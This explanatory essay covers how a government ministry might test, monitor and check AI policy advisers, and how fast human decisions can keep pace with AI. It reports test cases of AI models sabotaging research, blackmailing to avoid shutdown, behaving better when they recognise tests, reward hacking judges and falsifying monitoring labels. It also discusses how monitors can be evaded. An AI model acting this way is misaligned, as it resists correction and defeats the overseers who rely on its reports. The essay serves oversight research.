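The ministry can also ask the adviser how likely certain events are within the five weeks, such as the rival delegation circulating a text on inspections by Friday. Out of 50 events that a well-calibrated adviser considers 90% likely, about 45 should happen. If only 37 or 38 do, the adviser is probably overconfident. The analysts would have to start collecting these forecasts in the first week, and most of the forecasts would concern diplomatic routine rather than whether inspections work.

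A ministry can test an AI model more realistically by asking it to advise on past decisions, using only the files available at the time. But the model's training data may include the outcome, so good advice could come from memory rather than judgment. The best test cases are therefore decisions that never became public. For other cases, the ministry can change names and dates, then ask the model whether it recognises the case.

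### Asking the same question differently

To test for sycophancy, the analysts can ask the adviser whether to sign, first posing as the foreign minister and then as the defence minister. They can also reverse the order of the options, swap the country names or remove the deadline. Each version needs many runs because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. If the adviser recommends signing in 70 of 100 runs for one minister and 50 of 100 for the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. With only ten runs each, chance could easily explain a difference of seven to five.

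A detail as small as an AI's name can change how it behaves in a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI could sabotage research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, but a ministry that renames its adviser "Treaty Assistant" should still run its tests under the new name.

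An adviser whose operator has told it to favour signing will pass all these tests if it favours signing whoever asks. The analysts might expose this bias by asking about a similar treaty in which the operator has no stake, such as one limiting stocks of a chemical. If the adviser is confident that inspectors would find hidden chips but doubts that they would find equally well-hidden chemicals, it should be able to explain why.

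### Reviewers who share a blind spot

Asking three reviewers to look for flaws is much safer than asking one if their errors are independent. In that case, if each reviewer misses a particular flaw 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2^3).

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot. Perhaps all three learned from material that assumes a large data centre must have a visible power line. All three miss the flaw in the 10% of cases where it falls into the blind spot. In the other 90%, each reviewer misses it about 11% of the time, and all three miss it about 0.1% of the time. Overall, all three miss it about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often as independent reviewers would.

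Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. Two would both miss the flaw about 11% of the time, and a hundred would still all miss it 10% of the time. Halving their shared blind spot would help much more. Three reviewers would then all miss the flaw only about 5% of the time, even if each still missed 20% of flaws overall.

A ministry can test two AI systems for shared blind spots by planting 100 flaws in draft treaties and having both systems review them. If each misses about 20 and their errors are independent, about four flaws should get past both. If 11 do, the second system adds much less protection than its own miss rate suggests. The test can't reveal a blind spot that the people planting the flaws also have.

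A system from another developer, or a human specialist who hasn't read the AI's memo, is less likely to make the same errors as the AI. For the claim about inspectors, a trial search for a practice site is a better check than either, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the literature.

### Debate before a human judge

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either system chooses between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument.

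In early experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters were human, but not when they were AI systems. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% after hearing from a single human adviser. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. With the AI systems of the time, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing from one adviser, partly because the AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence.

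Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, read a short debate between two copies of the model, and chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. The debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

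Debate corrected some mistakes that a single adviser did not. But the method was right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and no minister should sign a treaty on that basis. The ministry's analysts might do better, since they know their subject and can spend days demanding evidence, while the study's participants read at most about 600 words.

The same experiments suggest that, after a debate, the six analysts should each write down a verdict and a level of confidence before they talk to one another. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgements were that confident. Combining people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

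AI judges would be faster, but they gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and told some members to start from a false belief. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they mixed several models, but did not raise it when every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.

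In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer about twice as often as outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. In the mixed panels, the outnumbered judges who were wrong changed their minds more often. One would expect this if copies share blind spots, but the mixed panels also had different personas and started out more accurate, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

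A full debate may also be more than the ministry needs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second (the critic) agree or object, and a weaker third (the judge) decide whether the answer was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's decisions, and the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

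For the ministry, that could mean asking one strong system from another developer for objections to the brief and having an analyst check each one. But five combinations is a small sample, and a judge can test an objection to a program by running the program, while many objections to a treaty clause would still have to be settled by judgement.

Developers can also train models by having them debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained this way exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Word limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error. A critic could object to the satellite figure in 150 words, but might need more to explain a loophole that depends on how three clauses interact.

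### Reading a model's internal activity

The other checks rely on what a system writes. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct them from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have carried.

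Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method on it, and the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. This matters for every other check, because an adviser that recognises planted flaws or old negotiations as tests may behave better on them than on real work. However, the training rewards descriptions for accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so they can be plausible and wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to confirm their main findings.

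Anthropic now uses monitors based on such translations on its models in production, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors are becoming more necessary. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

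A monitor of this kind wouldn't catch an unintentional mistake about satellites, because the model's internal representations would match what it wrote. The ministry would also need access to the activations, which developers of commercial models normally don't share. If the treaty would restrict the developer's business, the ministry would be relying on an interested party to report whether anything was wrong. It could avoid this by using one of the open models for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their tools, but that model might be a less capable adviser.

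### What a good record leaves open

Suppose the adviser has answered 300 questions that the ministry could check, without a single serious error. An adviser with a 1% chance of a serious error on each question would do this about 5% of the time (0.99^300). To rule out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the ministry would need about 3,000 answers without a serious error. These figures also apply only to questions like the ones the ministry checked. An adviser that predicts next month's elections well may still be poor at predicting whether a rival will evade inspections in 2035.

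A longer record of accurate answers may not help at all in detecting deliberate distortion. Suppose the analysts think there is a 5% chance that the adviser is misaligned and would distort only its advice on AI treaties. Such an adviser would answer questions about elections as accurately as an honest one, so after 300 accurate answers about elections, the analysts should still put the chance at 5%.

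Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how a good test result can mislead even a model's developer. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced its misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and mostly made the test less informative.

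Another kind of training generalised better. It used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This training produced the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a trustworthy policy adviser, because training on giving advice also improved how the model acted. Kutasov and colleagues still can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and in December Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly.

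Knowing how a supplier finished training its model isn't enough either. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had learned from earlier. The ministry should ask a supplier for results on tests that played no part in training, and keep its own test questions secret.

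### Checking without losing the speed

Thorough checking uses up the time that AI saves, but Cotra told 80,000 Hours that light checking may "hand the AIs the power to take over".

Suppose an AI writes in an hour a memo that would take an analyst ten days, and a thorough check takes four days. Analysts who check every memo can work only two and a half times as fast as they could without AI, even if the AI becomes a thousand times faster. In five weeks, the six analysts have 150 working days between them, enough to check 37 memos. If the AI systems write 1,000 memos and ten of them contain a deliberate slant, a random sample of 37 has slightly less than a one-in-three chance of including any of the ten.

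Most of the 1,000 memos won't affect the decision, so the analysts can do better than checking a random sample. They can list the claims that would reverse the recommendation if false, and check those. A dozen such checks, at four days each, would take 48 working days. The adviser shouldn't write the list, because an adviser trying to mislead the analysts could leave out the claim it had distorted. The analysts can also check less when a mistake is easy to undo. For example, bad advice about which delegation to meet first might waste only an afternoon.

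The other way to save time is to have AI systems do much of the checking. Cotra is fairly optimistic that early systems could help people control and align the next generation, which would then help with the one after. She also pointed out that people can set up software work so that mistakes get caught, whereas grant-making, her own field, still needs humans to catch them. Policy advice is probably more like grant-making.

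A moderately good monitor could still make a large difference. One that flags 90% of slanted memos and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones would pick out nine of the ten slanted memos and about 20 honest ones from the 1,000, and the analysts would have time to check all 29. But if the system writing the memos had learned to evade the monitor, or the monitor shared its motives, the analysts would spend their time on about 20 honest memos and conclude that the rest were fine. This worry has some empirical basis, since Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a case study in which AI models falsified the labels used for monitoring AI.

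## How much does the pace of human decisions limit the gains?

Even a fully checked brief has no effect until the minister has read it, the cabinet has agreed, the other governments have accepted the terms and the legislature has voted. AI can shorten the work before these steps much more than the steps themselves. How much these delays matter depends on how fast everything else is moving.

### A century in a decade

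*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a thought experiment in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

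MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that acceleration changes what happens only if it is uneven. If everything sped up tenfold, including the Kennedys' thinking, those 31 hours would hold as much deliberation as the 13 days did, and history would take the same course. Speeding up technology while people stay the same is equivalent to slowing people down. So in their second version of the experiment, technology changes at its historical rate, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. Kennedy still has 13 days, but he is awake for less than 22 hours of them.

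Using AI for governance research would make the acceleration less uneven, because analysis would speed up along with technology. In the second version, the minister would in effect have assistants who work through the night. She would wake each day to finished work, but would still have only 100 minutes to read it, question it and talk to her colleagues.

### How long treaties and laws take

A public decision usually includes six steps that people have to take themselves, although AI can help with all of them.

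| Step | What people do | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ministers and officials take in the options | Their attention and working hours |
| Consulting | Other ministries, companies and the public respond | Notice periods, and the time people need to form a view |
| Bargaining | The parties trade concessions | Trust, conflicting interests, instructions from home |
| Authorising | A cabinet or senior official approves the result | Meeting schedules and layers of approval |
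| Ratifying | Legislatures vote | Parliamentary calendars, and how many states must join |
| Carrying out | Agencies hire staff, train inspectors and enforce the rules | Recruitment, training and construction |

Governments began negotiating the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement in December 2021 and settled the main text in April 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Countries finalize historic pandemic agreement after three years* (2025). The World Health Assembly adopted it that May, but countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines (WHO, 2026). Countries have extended the talks on the annex, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. If they meet it, ratification can begin almost five and a half years after negotiations started.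 The agreement takes effect only 30 days after the 60th ratification, according to WHO.

Some of this slowness is deliberate. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That week they discussed, among other subjects, the term "pathogens with pandemic potential". An AI system could work out the consequences of 50 definitions in an afternoon, but the governments would still have to agree on one.

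European Union laws typically take less time. In the 2019–2024 term, laws that passed at first reading took an average of 17 months, and those that needed a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The AI Act took longer than most, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the final law's publication in July 2024. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the EU amended the law in 2026, and it will take full effect only in 2028.

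The Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, while negotiating the AI Act. If the law had taken the average 17 months, the EU would have finished in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and would probably have written much less about such models. The delay therefore improved the law's coverage of them. But at ten times the pace of change, the three years of negotiation would have contained more than 30 years of ordinary progress, and the negotiators would have faced something as new as ChatGPT every few months.

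The UN talks on autonomous weapons are slower still. In 2013, the parties to a convention on conventional weapons decided to meet informally about weapons that can attack without human control. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to keep talking for two more years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they aim to work out a possible accord by 2028 but have not committed to binding rules. A proposal by seven countries to start negotiating a rulebook failed.

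The official expert group spent very little of that time in meetings. The UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists 62 days of meetings between 2017 and 2023, or about nine days a year, and the office scheduled another ten days for 2025. The group affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. More days might not have helped, because the group met most in 2021, for 20 days, and adopted no substantive report that year.

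The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the conference that "Diplomats are very slow", but slow talks benefit a state that wants to develop a weapon without restrictions. Better analysis might find terms such a state would accept, but it can't do much about a state that prefers no agreement to any agreement on offer.

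### What faster analysis can gain

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a process gets faster. It is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the work they can share:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole process becomes. *S* cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* gets.

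Suppose a treaty takes 24 months, 14 of them for analysis and ten for the human steps, so *p* is 14/24, or about 0.58. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the analysis takes about four days, but the whole process still takes 10.1 months and is only 2.4 times faster. The last column below shows how much ordinary technological change would happen during the process if technology were advancing at ten times its normal pace.

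| What gets faster | Total time | Overall gain | Ordinary change in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | None | 20 years |
| Analysis, 10 times | 11.4 months | 2.1 times | 9.5 years |
| Analysis, 100 times | 10.1 months | 2.4 times | 8.5 years |
| Analysis, 1,000 times | 10.0 months | 2.4 times | 8.3 years |
| Analysis, 100 times, and human steps, 2 times | 5.1 months | 4.7 times | 4.3 years |

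Once the analysis is 100 times faster, making it another ten times faster saves less than four days, while halving the time the human steps take saves five months. A ministry in this position should keep trying to shorten the human steps long after it stops paying for faster analysis.

Even with the AI, the ministry would also be worse off than before the intelligence explosion. A treaty that took 24 months used to be two years out of date when it took effect, and now it would be more than eight years out of date. To get back to two years, the whole process would have to take 2.4 months, so the human steps would have to become more than four times faster.

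The split between analysis and human steps is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If analysis takes 90% of the time, as it might for a research institute's report, making it 100 times faster makes the whole process about nine times faster. If analysis takes only 10%, which may be closer to its share in the autonomous-weapons talks, the whole process becomes only about 1.1 times as fast.

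It is also hard to tell how much time goes to study and how much to human decisions. Negotiations often look slow because each delegation takes every new proposal home to study. Suppose talks go through ten rounds, each with two weeks of study and one week of bargaining. All 30 weeks would count as negotiation, but if AI cut each study period to a day, the talks would take less than 12 weeks.

Some of the time taken by the EU's political process goes to analysis and text work. Before the 2024 European elections, negotiators had to finish political deals by 9 February to leave time for translation and legal editing before Parliament's last session in late April, according to Table.Media's *Emergency procedure to ensure adoption until the election*. AI could probably cut much of that ten-week wait, although lawyers would still want to confirm that every language version means the same thing.

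AI could also make the human steps longer. If every delegation can produce a hundred well-argued amendments overnight, the other delegations have to respond to them. In the 24-month example, the overall gain falls from 2.4 times to 1.8 times if the human steps grow from 10 months to 13.

Amdahl's law also assumes that people want the same work done sooner. The ministry might prefer to use AI to do 100 times as much analysis and sign a better treaty on the original date. During an intelligence explosion, that would be worthwhile only if the treaty's subject stayed roughly the same while people negotiated. A rule against attacking hospitals might still make sense after 20 years of ordinary change, but a limit on training runs probably wouldn't.

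### Steps that have to come in order

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra used an agreement between the United States and China as an example of a human bottleneck. AI systems could help work out what terms would benefit both countries and how to enforce them. But people from both countries would probably still have to meet, talk, and reach a decision they feel good about and can ratify.

During the pandemic, European Union negotiators had to work remotely. The European Parliament found that this changed the atmosphere of trust created by face-to-face discussions. Even so, Parliament adopted 176 laws under its ordinary procedure between the 2019 elections and the end of 2021, 24 more than in the same part of the previous term. People can evidently do a lot of bargaining remotely, but the EU's three institutions negotiate with each other constantly and can rely on courts to enforce the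 result, advantages that two rival states lack.

Cotra also thinks an idea has to circulate for years before leaders consider it a real option. A treaty to slow AI progress and use the extra computing for safety is one such idea. If no minister has heard of it, nobody will ask the AI systems to work out the details. The 24 months in the example start only after someone has proposed the treaty, so they don't include this delay.

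Some of the thinking also has to happen in order. Cotra said that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each hard to reach without the one before. A hundred AI systems can look for the first insight at once, but they can't usefully look for the second until one of them finds the first. Wiblin said that a language model also writes its answer one piece at a time, so doubling the computing power doesn't necessarily halve the wait.

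Suppose a new way of verifying chip use needs four insights in sequence, and each takes at least two days to find and confirm, however many AI systems work on it. The ministry would then need at least eight days, almost a quarter of the five weeks, and the minister couldn't start bargaining over the method until it existed. The assumed 100-fold speedup in analysis is therefore too high for problems of this kind, but about right or too low for searching old treaties, which many systems can do at the same time.

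### When governments act within days

Governments can also move quickly, so the ten months of human steps in the example are not fixed. The British government introduced its emergency coronavirus bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the treaty was in force by October. The Council of the European Union's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2024) lists 73 legislative acts from one four-day session, the last before the 2024 elections.

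In all three cases, most of the work had been done earlier. British officials had spent years drafting a bill for an influenza pandemic, and much of the coronavirus law came from it. The European Parliament voted on deals that negotiators had finished more than two months before. The three nuclear powers had been holding formal talks on a test ban since 1958. AI could do much of this kind of preparation. For example, it could keep draft treaties ready for many emergencies, as long as someone had asked for them and officials knew they existed.

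The test-ban negotiators also got their quick result by leaving out underground tests. Their talks had stalled over inspections to detect those tests, which the nuclear powers then continued for decades. The ministry could similarly agree to ban only data centres large enough for satellites to see. That might take weeks instead of months to negotiate, but it would permit the thousand-chip sites that most worry the analysts.

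Decisions in the Cuban Missile Crisis were fast for a different reason. Very few people had to agree. Kennedy could order a naval blockade without a vote in Congress, and the ships already existed. The blockade was also easier to undo than an air strike. The 13 days of the crisis gave the president and his advisers time to reconsider and still respond. Many of the advisers favoured an air strike in the first days and changed their minds as they argued, which supports Robert Kennedy's view that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a riskier decision.

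A deadline set from above can work similarly inside one organisation. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive that requires the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The directive operates within existing law and one chain of command, so no other government has to consent. But such an order is much easier to issue than to meet, and Enow gives no evidence on how often the Pentagon has met the deadline.

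Enow also argues that slow democratic procedures help governments find risks they would miss if they rushed. Her main example is China's covid-tracking apps, whose false positives confined millions of people to lockdown with no effective way to challenge the result. One case can't show how often delay prevents mistakes, but this one shows that some of the time spent on human steps is useful. Consultation gives the people affected a chance to object, and a ministry that skips it may learn of a problem only after the rule is in force.

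Cotra has had to make funding decisions quickly before, on a smaller scale. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable foundation could not pay many of the grants it had promised, and Open Philanthropy stepped in. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 in roughly six weeks and couldn't look into any of them very deeply. Moving that fast was probably reasonable, because each grant was small enough to limit how much money a bad one could waste. She thought her organisation would need a different process to spend a billion dollars on a single line of work, since its usual one passes a proposal up through two to four layers of staff.

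An intelligence explosion may not resemble these emergencies closely enough to make governments act as fast. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and hospitals were filling up in March 2020, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people may never agree that something serious is happening if each advance in AI is modest. Rivals may also interpret the same evidence differently. A government that expects to win may treat rapid improvement in AI as an opportunity, even if its rivals see it as a warning that they could lose control of the technology.

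Emergency decisions also take up most of a leader's attention, so a government can make only a limited number of them a year. Suppose an ordinary year brings three decisions that each need two weeks of the cabinet's full attention. Together they take six weeks, which leaves most of the year for other work. At ten times the pace, the same cabinet would face 30 such decisions a year, which would take 60 weeks. AI labour could prepare all 30 briefs in time, but the cabinet would have to delay, rush or delegate some of the decisions.

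## Can decisions be made faster without handing them to AI?

Governments could shorten the human steps in several ways, most of which leave people in charge. The times below are rough guesses for a decision that would normally take many months.

| Remedy | How it works | Time from event to action | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger agreed in advance | People choose the response early and act when a measurement crosses a line | Days | The chance to fit the response to what happened |
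| Standing body with emergency powers | A small group can impose temporary rules | Days to weeks | The consent of everyone outside the group |
| AI delegates | AI systems look for a deal within set limits, and people accept or reject it | Weeks to months, since ratification remains | Some of the trust that negotiators build in person |
| Approval by default | An AI's proposal takes effect unless a person objects | The length of the objection period | Assurance that anyone considered it |
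| Full delegation | The AI decides and acts | Minutes | Human control of the decision |

### Deciding before the event

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on a trigger point to mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They attach no response to the trigger, so it would only settle whether the explosion had begun. Governments would save more time if they also agreed on what happens next. For example, the ministry and its rival could promise that once AI does half of that labour, both will declare their large data centres within 10 days and admit inspectors within 30. They would still need months to negotiate and ratify this, but they could finish before the emergency.

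"Half the labour" is hard to measure because the result depends on what is counted. By OpenAI's count of agent and human workdays, AI's share had already reached 76% in mid-August, but its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. A company that expects the trigger to restrict it will prefer whichever measure delays the trigger, so the agreement has to name the measure and the people who will check it.

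The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives other examples of possible triggers, such as an AI discovering an efficient attack on a major encryption system, or misaligned AI causing more than a set amount of harm. These events would be easier to recognise, but the danger might already be serious by the time they happened.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposed a similar scheme for AI companies in 2023, in which developers pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is strong support, but the experts had nothing to lose by agreeing, and a company that paused might lose its lead.

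A trigger also covers only the dangers that people thought of beforehand. For surprises, governments need someone who can act without a new law or treaty. The UN Security Council did this on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when it required all 189 UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Only 15 states sat on the Council, and their resolution didn't define terrorism. The Council can act that fast only when no permanent member vetoes the decision, and the five permanent members include the United States and China.

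An emergency body for AI would be less dangerous if its orders expired after, say, 30 days unless legislatures confirmed them. The body could then act before legislators voted. Expiry works for an order to suspend a training run, but not for an order to share a model, because the recipient could keep a copy.

### Delegates and default approval

The AI delegates that Vaintrob described can explore many possible deals before people choose one. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a delegate can forget what it learned, which would let governments use information they would never tell each other. Suppose the ministry demands 12 inspections a year but would accept six, while its rival offers three but would accept nine. Human negotiators might give up without discovering that any number from six to nine would work. Two delegates that knew the real limits could report only that both sides would accept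 seven, then erase everything else they had learned.

Each government might still lie to its own delegate to get a better deal. If the ministry claims to need eight inspections and the rival claims to tolerate only seven, the delegates will report that no deal exists. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in a simple sale where neither side can be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they find every such deal without an outside subsidy. Delegates could therefore save weeks of bargaining and still miss some agreements. The governments would also have to verify that the delegates forget. Current agents have also negotiated poorly in tests.

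Approval by default saves time at the next step. NATO already uses a version called the silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless a member objects by a deadline. It works best when people have time to read the drafts. The ministry's six analysts have 48 working hours a day between them, so if AI systems send them 40 proposals a day, they can spend 72 minutes on each proposal. At 400 a day, they can spend about seven minutes on each. The analysts would keep their right to object, but they would exercise much less judgement, especially since people tend to accept machine advice too readily.

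The ministry could limit the number of proposals and occasionally include a bad one to see whether anyone objects. It could also reserve default approval for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as the agenda for a technical meeting. A proposal that is hard to undo would lapse unless a named official approved it.

### How competition leads to delegation

A government that starts by taking advice from AI may end up delegating decisions to it because its rivals act faster. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he said that senior American officers want to keep people in control, but that success on the battlefield will ultimately decide how armies fight. If one side's machines make faster but worse decisions, the other side may still feel it has to automate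 too.

Militaries have already delegated some decisions to machines because people are too slow. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had defenses that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew turns them on. Scharre expects this kind of automated fighting to spread over several decades, until swarms of drones react to each other along a whole front while people can only adjust their general instructions. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a conflict faster than anyone can stop it.

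He takes the name from flash crashes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, a computer program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on American shares. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more between them.

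The contracts' price plunged within minutes, until a safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in them for five seconds. Their price then stabilised and began to recover, according to the US market regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Many individual shares kept falling, and some briefly sold for a penny. The selling program had followed its instructions, but the crash came largely from how it interacted with other traders, which nobody could have found by testing the program alone.

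The exchange could pause everyone's trading at once because all trades in those contracts went through it. Scharre points out that nobody can call a timeout in a war. He considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but thinks militaries need some equivalent of these circuit breakers.

The ministry could face a slower version of the same pressure. Say its rival uses AI to choose trade sanctions within an hour, while the ministry takes ten days to respond. The minister might first let her AI's responses take effect unless she objects, then let it respond within limits without her review. If both states do this, their systems could go through months' worth of retaliation in one night. A circuit breaker is more practical here than in a war, because sanctions are public. The two states could agree that no automated sanction takes effect for 24 hours, and that ministers must talk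 after the third round of sanctions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this process happening across society. People may voluntarily hand one function after another to more competent AI systems, and those who hesitate may fall behind their competitors. Each step can be reasonable on its own even if nobody would have chosen the final result.

Scharre's evidence for flash wars is mostly analogy. Automated defences have rarely operated in combat, although Patriot missile systems were involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003. He expects armies to be cautious and AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which already happens at machine speed. Limits on automation are therefore more urgent for cyber operations than for treaty negotiations, where governments usually have at least a few days to reply.

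### Who answers for the decision

If a minister signs a bad treaty, parliament can question her and voters can remove her government. If her AI agreed the terms by itself, she could say she never saw the damaging clause, and the AI's developer could say the ministry set the AI's limits. A law could make her responsible for everything the AI agrees to. This would encourage her to set narrow limits, but she would also have to answer for decisions she had no time to examine.

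Better AI wouldn't remove the objection about legitimacy. Even if an AI always chose the best treaty, citizens could reasonably want a say in how much risk their country takes or what it gives up. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a large shift of resources across agencies, companies and markets.

People can also notice when a situation doesn't fit the rules. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Scharre doubts that an AI would have had that flexibility, since there is no data on real surprise attacks to train one on. The case shows the value of giving someone time to question a warning, but not that people are generally better, because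 another officer might have reported an attack.

The best reply to these objections is that slow decisions also harm people, often ones who never agreed to wait. Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer among British factory workers in 1955, but Britain didn't ban it completely until 1999. Requiring human approval at every step can look cautious while people die from the delay. Still, industry resistance probably caused more of that 44-year delay than slow paperwork did, and a government under that pressure might have told its AI to wait too.

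The case for delegating a decision to AI depends heavily on whether people can reverse a mistake. Suppose delegation would save ten weeks, each week of delay costs £1 billion, and the AI is five percentage points more likely than ministers to make a serious error. If correcting the error would cost £50 billion in total, the expected loss is £2.5 billion and the saving is £10 billion. If the error is permanent and costs £300 billion, the expected loss is £15 billion, so the ministers should decide. This calculation leaves out legitimacy, which might rule out delegation even when the saving exceeds the expected loss.

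### Slowing AI development instead

Governments could also keep their current procedures and slow the technology. If technology advanced at 2.5 times its normal pace instead of ten times, a treaty that took ten months would be about two years out of date when it took effect, instead of more than eight.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a pause can be partial. By default, she expects nearly all AI labour to go into making better AI, but people could make a series of small pauses and shift more labour to protective work each time. She would rather see AI advance slowly than stop for ten years and then jump ahead. She might even support advancing AI capabilities a little further if the resulting systems were much better at defending against pandemics but still controllable.

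Halving the labour spent on capabilities might not halve the pace of progress, because companies would keep their most productive projects and progress also depends on computing for experiments. A partial pause is also hard to enforce. When Wiblin suggested that companies sign a contract to spend half their computing on safety, Cotra said the contract would probably break competition law. A government could require the spending, but someone would have to define safety research and send auditors to ask team leaders what they were working on. Cotra doubted that regulators had enough technical expertise.

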